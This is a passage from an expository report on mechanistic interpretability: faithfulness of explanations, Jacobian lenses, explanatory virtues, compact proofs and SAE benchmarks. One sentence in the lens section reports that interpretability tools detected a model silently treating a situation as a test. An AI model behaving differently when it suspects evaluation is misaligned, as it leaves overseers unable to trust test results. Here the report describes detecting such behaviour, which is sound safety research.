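### The same outputs by different steps

They use the ur-explanation as the target for defining explanatory faithfulness. An explanation E is faithful to a model M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives at each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ. Behavioural faithfulness, an older and weaker notion, requires only that the outputs agree.

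A network that receives two numbers, a and b, and returns a² − b² could be explained in two ways. It might square both numbers and then subtract, or it might compute their sum and difference and then multiply them, since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). For 5 and 3, both explanations give 16, but the first predicts 25 and 9 in the middle layer, while the second predicts 8 and 2. If the middle layer contains 8 and 2, only the second explanation is faithful. If someone then sets the second middle value to zero, the first explanation predicts an output of 25, but the network returns 0.

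Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast between behaviour and mechanism misleading at best. They note that philosophers of science have long treated behaviour as evidence about mechanisms, especially behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown. Suppose the network that computes the difference of two squares rounds every intermediate result to two significant digits. For 101 and 100, the right answer is 201. Squaring first gives 10,201 and 10,000, which both round to 10,000, so the output is 0. Multiplying the sum, rounded to 200, by the difference, 1, gives 200. An observer can therefore tell from the size of the error which method the network uses, without looking inside it.

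A more serious problem is that matching activations may not be enough either. Suppose a is larger than b in all the data. A third explanation might say that the network multiplies the sum by the absolute value of the difference. Its intermediate values and outputs match the network's on every input in D, but it describes a different computation. If a researcher changes the middle layer from (8, 2) to (8, −2), the network returns −16, while the third explanation predicts 16. Both explanations fully satisfy the formal definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure to match at each stage, and this stricter wording is preferable.

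SAEs have the same gap, because they describe the activations at one point in the network but not how it computes the activations at the next. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik et al. train SAEs to make the computation sparse as well, so that each feature going into a part of the network affects only a few of the features coming out. These SAEs preserved the model's performance about as well as ordinary ones do. The computation became sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones, which suggests that training the language model creates this sparsity. This is better evidence for the explanatory view than the no-miracles argument is, although a computation can be sparse without people understanding it.

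### One account or several

The definition so far covers only how an explanation relates to the network. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, begins with a developer and a regulator who study the same plot of a model's behaviour and disagree about whether it explains anything. Properties such as faithfulness and sparsity describe how the plot relates to the model, but how well it explains the behaviour also depends on the question someone is asking.

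Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user already has and on what the user wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Yet they also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, which is hard to reconcile with this view.

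Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a system has a single true decomposition. Biologists give mechanistic explanations at the level of organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains that step by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, it needn't be a fault that a larger SAE splits a smaller one's feature into narrower ones, since the two SAEs may suit different purposes.

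The right level of detail can depend on the audience, but whether an explanation is faithful does not. In the arithmetic example, one researcher may report a sum and a difference while another traces the individual weights that produce them, and both can be correct. The account with the squares is wrong at either level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore only need the network's computation to rule out some explanations, not all but one. The audience can choose among those that remain.

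### Concepts that people may lack

A faithful explanation doesn't help people who can't understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those its human interpreter has. People could learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or good teaching. Alien concepts are the ones they could never grasp.

The principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle is inspired by universality in computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle, and ask others to formalise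 it and then prove or refute it. They argue that the field needs the weak form, because if most of what drives a model's behaviour is beyond human understanding, better tools will only produce faithful accounts that nobody can use.

The analogy with computers is of limited help because a person with enough paper and patience could simulate a network by carrying out every multiplication and still learn nothing about why it works. An appendix partly addresses this by suggesting that the explanation should be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. But that condition allows a wide range of lengths. For a trillion parameters, a length equal to the square root would be a million bits, or a short book. Dividing a trillion by its logarithm also meets the condition and gives about 25 billion bits, or some 3,000 long books. The paper also doesn't define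 the complexity class. If the class contained whatever people can understand, the strong principle would be true but uninformative.

"Most" is also a doubtful threshold. Someone who wants to detect a single kind of deception may need only a few concepts, even if the rest of the model remains obscure. Understanding 90% of what matters would help little if the dangerous behaviour were in the other 10%. The weak principle is better suited to understanding networks in general than to particular safety tasks.

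Some sceptics think a network's performance and interpretability inherently conflict. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds that it is wiser to judge claims one by one than to dismiss a whole field. One such claim is that people can learn concepts from machines. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, builds on this possibility and treats interpretability as two-way communication. A good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated, and Ayonrinde argues that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. He proposes "concept enrichment", in which researchers use the AI's representations to teach people new concepts. Its two versions are called Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, names that suggest teaching before the explanation and dialogue during it.

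A 2023 chess study by Schut and colleagues comes close to directly testing whether people can learn a machine's concepts. According to *Week 10*, a page of Bau Lab course notes, the researchers extracted concepts from a chess program and kept those that were teachable and rarely appeared in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied them with explanations, and then took another test. Schut and colleagues reported that the players improved, so people can learn at least some machine concepts. But the researchers had selected for teachability, and the players were among the best alive, so the result is weak evidence of what share of a machine's concepts people could learn.

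Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes how researchers do this: they freeze a model and train only the numbers that represent one new word, using examples of what the word should mean. In an early experiment, the examples were terse, one-sentence answers, and the ordinary word "lack" turned out to be a "machine-only synonym" for the new word. The concept was familiar to people, and only its association with "lack" was strange. A concept that people couldn't describe even after seeing many examples would be a harder case for optimism.

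### From a readout to an explanation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ Lens improves on. Researchers use both lenses to look for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. In the heart example, a successful reading would show "heart" in the middle layers, although the model only writes "four".

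A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. For the J-lens, the inputs are the activation hₗ at layer l and the outputs are the activations at the final layer, for the same token and those after it. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, averages these tables over 1,000 prompts to get one table Jₗ per layer, and then computes

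reading = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. As an example without the rescaling, suppose hₗ = (1, 2) and Jₗ has rows (0, 1) and (3, 0). Then Jₗhₗ = (2, 3). If W has the row (0, 1) for "heart" and (1, 0) for "lung", "heart" scores 3 and "lung" scores 2, so "heart" ranks first.

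The J-lens average includes many positions whose gradients are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Like the R-lens, another variant, their method replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a rule for tracing an output back to its causes. Finally, they remove meaningless tokens from the results. The resulting J++ Lens is still a single matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly.

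Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested the method on models with 9 to 284 billion parameters. The expected intermediate word was among the top ten in 55.2% of cases, compared with 35.7% for the J-lens and 37.7% for the R-lens. In an example that goes from a prompt to "heart" to "four chambers", relevant words appeared at layer 24 instead of layer 40. However, the score depends on which steps the researchers expect the model to take. If a model got to "four" without computing "heart", the test would count a correct reading as a failure.

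A more faithful readout is not necessarily an explanation. The following analysis is this report's own, not Ayonrinde and Lindsey's. A reading of "heart" at layer 24 is model-level because it comes from the network's own activations, but it is only partly ontic. The activation is real, but showing that it represents "heart" also requires showing that the model uses it and that copying it elsewhere misleads the model. A high recall score is mainly evidence about information, the first of Harding's three tests.

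The reading fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it gives an intermediate step without showing how the earlier layers produced "heart" or how the later ones turned it into "four". The Jacobian does measure effects on the final layer, but an average over many prompts may not describe what happens in this one. The reading also leaves gaps by design, since Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts they find as a small set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. It is hard to falsify too, because the word "heart" alone predicts little. We can test the claim that replacing "heart" with "kidney" will change the answer, but that claim goes beyond the readout. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) defines a lens with suitable caution as something whose output is "maybe causally relevant".

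Readings can still become part of an explanation when combined with experiments that begin to supply the chain of causes a list of words lacks. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what individual neurons add to the activations, then switched neurons off to see what changed. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

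Another limit of the lens matters for explanatory optimism. It can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so an alien concept would show up as a few loosely related words or as noise. Longer descriptions don't remove this difficulty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the descriptions explanations, but acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful or interpretable. Still, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they confirmed their findings by other means. Such a description would not meet the four-part definition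 of a mechanistic explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach no value judgement to the label, and a safety team can act on a warning before anyone understands the mechanism behind it.

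## How to judge which explanation is better

Two explanations can both meet the four conditions for a mechanistic explanation and still contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a real case where two research teams studied the same kind of small network and proposed different algorithms for it. To judge which explanation people should prefer, they list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

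### How many explanations can fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such rivals are. They trained tiny networks on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The networks were small enough to search almost exhaustively for rivals.

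They searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then for logic gates that match the neurons' activations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 error-free circuits. Each could be matched to logic gates in an average of 536 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations. For the second search, they tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

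One neuron can have two readings. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", or as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

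These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may contain redundant copies. They also count a circuit as perfect if its outputs are right, even if the full network doesn't rely on it, so a test of explanatory faithfulness should exclude some of these circuits. But the search that started from algorithms used interventions, and it also rarely found a single answer.

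One response is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. Another is to add criteria for choosing among them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone would be enough, since having one extra node seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Four sources of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their criteria from four accounts of explanation. The Bayesian account uses probabilities. Let E be an explanation, B the background theory and x the data behind the explanation, made up of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. Then

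prior = P(E | B)

accuracy = P(x | E)

descriptiveness = Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

co-explanation = log P(x | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation fits each observation separately, and co-explanation measures how much it gains by connecting them. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a network has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, but both answers depend on the same component, so they are either both right or both wrong. If the network gets both right, the explanation's accuracy is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if it had treated the answers as independent. Descriptiveness is −2 bits and co-explanation is +1 bit.

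Precision, power and unification are the corresponding averages over the data we would expect if the explanation were true. They measure how much an explanation rules out. For example, "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". A precise explanation can still be wrong, so precision is only useful together with accuracy.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria for judging theories. Scope here means unification. Fruitfulness is accuracy on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. For example, in 1919 astronomers observed starlight bending near the sun by the amount Einstein had predicted.

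Simplicity can be measured in three ways. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can give different results. In the earlier example, the SAE with 45 active features was more parsimonious but less concise than the one with 50. A million digits of π take over three million bits to write out, but a short program can generate them.

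The physicist David Deutsch adds to falsifiability the requirement that an explanation should be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Other gods and other quarrels would predict the same seasons. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains why the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, and changing any detail would spoil the prediction. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

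hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity.

This formula largely repeats two other virtues. If every extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability, hv is the logarithm of the product of accuracy and prior, which is how a Bayesian would rank explanations anyway. The formula penalises the myth because someone could delete the gods and save words without losing a prediction, whereas Deutsch objects that the gods are interchangeable.

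In the nomological account, from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, an explanation is better when it appeals to general laws. Citing a law isn't a mechanistic explanation by itself, but a mechanism that follows from a law about networks could explain many networks at once. This virtue therefore overlaps with unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that cataloguing a model's features may be like naming beetles without learning how they evolved.

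They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they don't assign weights.

### How existing methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate methods by how much each rewards these virtues. Clustering activations simplifies a network but doesn't identify causes. SAEs do well on accuracy and falsifiability, and they offer some co-explanation because one dictionary is used for all the activations at a layer. But SAE explanations may be easy to vary, because features that barely affect the model's output are effectively free parameters and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Choosing among them by description length limits the growth of the dictionary.

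Circuit analysis gives causal explanations that researchers can test with interventions. They want a circuit to behave like the network, to keep doing so when they remove the same parts from both, and to contain nothing unnecessary. A circuit can't always meet all three criteria. Researchers also tend to study circuits one at a time, so the method scores poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws.

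Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which can evaluate a causal explanation from any source and put numbers on its accuracy and simplicity together.

### What a compact proof is

A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than running every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build such a proof by combining a program that computes a number from the network's weights with an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The program could always return zero, which is valid but useless, or run every input, which is exact but slow. A good explanation of the network makes it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with little computation. A wrong explanation can lead to a low guarantee but not a false one.

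They trained 151 small Transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs. The models attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copy what they attend to. Running a model on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that splits the model into its separate paths and checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations. Proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%, because the explanation doesn't match the weights exactly. Without one refinement, the guarantee for that number of operations is 34.9%.

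### Two accounts of one network

The dispute that prompted *Evaluating Explanations* concerns permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation from that set. Mathematicians call the set a group and call combining two permutations multiplication. The networks learn to multiply all 14,400 pairs. They have one hidden layer, where each neuron adds a learned number for the first permutation to one for the second and replaces negative totals with zero (an operation called ReLU). The results raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers.

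In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm from representation theory, which uses matrices to study groups. A representation assigns every permutation x a matrix ρ(x) such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The trace is largest when z = xy, because ρ(xyz⁻¹) is then the identity matrix.

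Clock arithmetic is a simpler example. Each hour is a rotation by 30 degrees, and the trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ. For 9 + 5, rotating back by the answer 2 leaves no rotation and gives a score of 2, while rotating back by 3 leaves 30 degrees and gives 1.73. In the network for five items, two such traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the remaining variation did no harm.

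In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found a different pattern. Almost every neuron responded the same way to all the permutations within a block called a coset. For example, the permutations that move item 1 to place 3 form a coset.

A neuron can check whether item 1 ends up in place 5 by adding two numbers, one for each permutation. The first number depends only on where the first permutation moves item 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The second depends only on which place the second permutation moves to place 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The total is zero exactly when the two places match, so that item 1 ends up in place 5. A positive total is evidence against that outcome, and enough such neurons can rule out every wrong answer.

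Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation where it only involves the numbers 1 and −1. They showed that if the network counted shared cosets, the scores would correlate with the traces even without matrix multiplication. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative totals counted too, and the network's error fell. Their account predicts this drop, and they argued that the matrix multiplication account doesn't.

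### How later work combined them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. For the representation these networks mainly use, there are five evenly spaced vectors b₁ to b₅ in four dimensions, and multiplying by any of the matrices only swaps them around. There is at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, and together these neurons compute

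score(z) = −Σ [bᵢ · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)bⱼ] × ReLU[a · (bᵢ − bⱼ)]

where a is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all pairs.

For the right answer, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity and leaves every vector in place. Terms with i = j vanish because the ReLU factor is zero. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two different ones is −1/4, so each remaining term adds a quarter of its ReLU factor, the most it can add. A wrong answer moves some vectors onto others, and the dot product in those terms is 1, which lowers the score. The right answer therefore gets the highest score, barring exact ties.

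Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers have this form exactly when they fit a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

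To test the accounts, they wrote programs that build an idealised network from each explanation. Each program computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is 5 and the largest possible difference is 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 6, the proof doesn't count that input, even if the network gets it right. In the new account, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so one run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs.

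| Method, for 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from the new account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. In many of the failures, the vector a varied between terms or some pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 networks with neither fault, the average was 91.7%. The representation account alone gave no useful guarantee, because it doesn't explain how ReLU would multiply matrices.

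The case depended mainly on precision and causal detail. The coset account specifies which totals must be zero but not how far from zero the others are, so it also fits networks that would fail at the task. The new account rules these networks out. It also does better on co-explanation, because it explains both teams' findings and the puzzle about frequencies. It would not have won on simplicity in the everyday sense, because it is harder to state than either of its rivals.

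The result supports the new account more strongly than it counts against the coset account. Wu and colleagues note that a guarantee of zero may only reflect needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe and got similar results, so those interventions are weak evidence for that account.

### Objections and replies

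Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict, for example when extra detail makes an explanation more accurate but less simple. They would discard an explanation if another is both more accurate and simpler, and let people choose among the rest according to their purposes. This works well for compact proofs, which produce two numbers. With a dozen virtues, few explanations will beat another on all of them, so the framework will often not determine which is better.

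Simplicity also depends on the language. The shortest program for something varies with the programming language, and a description is shorter for readers who already know representation theory. The standard reply is that a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes any result by at most a fixed number of bits. That helps with long explanations but not with rival explanations that differ by a few bits, as many explanations of XOR might. Compact proofs avoid part of the problem by measuring computation, though a proof that takes little computation to check isn't necessarily easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure of simplicity an open question.

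The most serious practical objection to compact proofs is that they are hard to scale. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound. If each of 100 components may be off by 0.1, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10, although independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 1. The guarantee can then fall to zero even when the explanation is nearly right. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest number but not for giving honest advice. Compact proofs also hardly help on very small tasks. XOR has only four basic inputs, so running them all takes little compute, and a compact proof would hardly help to choose among its thousands of explanations.

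Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, and present compact proofs as a standard to aim for. They cite forthcoming work by Jaburi and others on fine-tuning networks to match their explanations. This could make proofs easier, but the proofs would apply to the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

### Testing sparse autoencoders in practice

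For language models, researchers rely on benchmarks instead. Ayonrinde is a co-author of one for SAEs, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*. It has eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can write a label for a feature and use it to predict when the feature is active |
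| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature, such as "starts with S", misses cases that other features have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
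| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

These tests measure accuracy, and they measure parsimony by the number of active features. Several also measure usefulness on a practical task, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as a kind of fruitfulness. The tests don't measure conciseness, although Ayonrinde and the two lead authors explored an evaluation based on description length. They also don't check for general laws or a complete causal chain from input to output.

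Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight evaluations at the usual levels of sparsity, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. For most other designs, larger dictionaries made absorption worse. This supports the argument in Ayonrinde's compression paper that good reconstruction with few active features is an inadequate goal.

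Two of those five evaluations, TPP and SCR, have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the suite, which he had helped to build. When he ran TPP repeatedly on the same SAE, removing 50 features each time, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP scores at the same setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

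The Matryoshka result still has support from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, but the other audited measures were also noisier than researchers had assumed. The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, and even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design. So researchers who choose between similar SAEs based on one run may be choosing by chance.

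The audit assumes that trained features are worth comparing. Chanin cites a February 2026 study that questions this, in which Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, SAEBench had compared its SAEs with an easier baseline, individual numbers from the raw activations, and all of them beat it.

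The random baselines test whether SAE explanations are hard to vary, which none of the eight evaluations does directly. If replacing the learned features with random ones gives the same score, the score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned. A good score then isn't evidence that the network uses the learned features, though they could still differ from the random ones in ways these tests are too coarse to detect.
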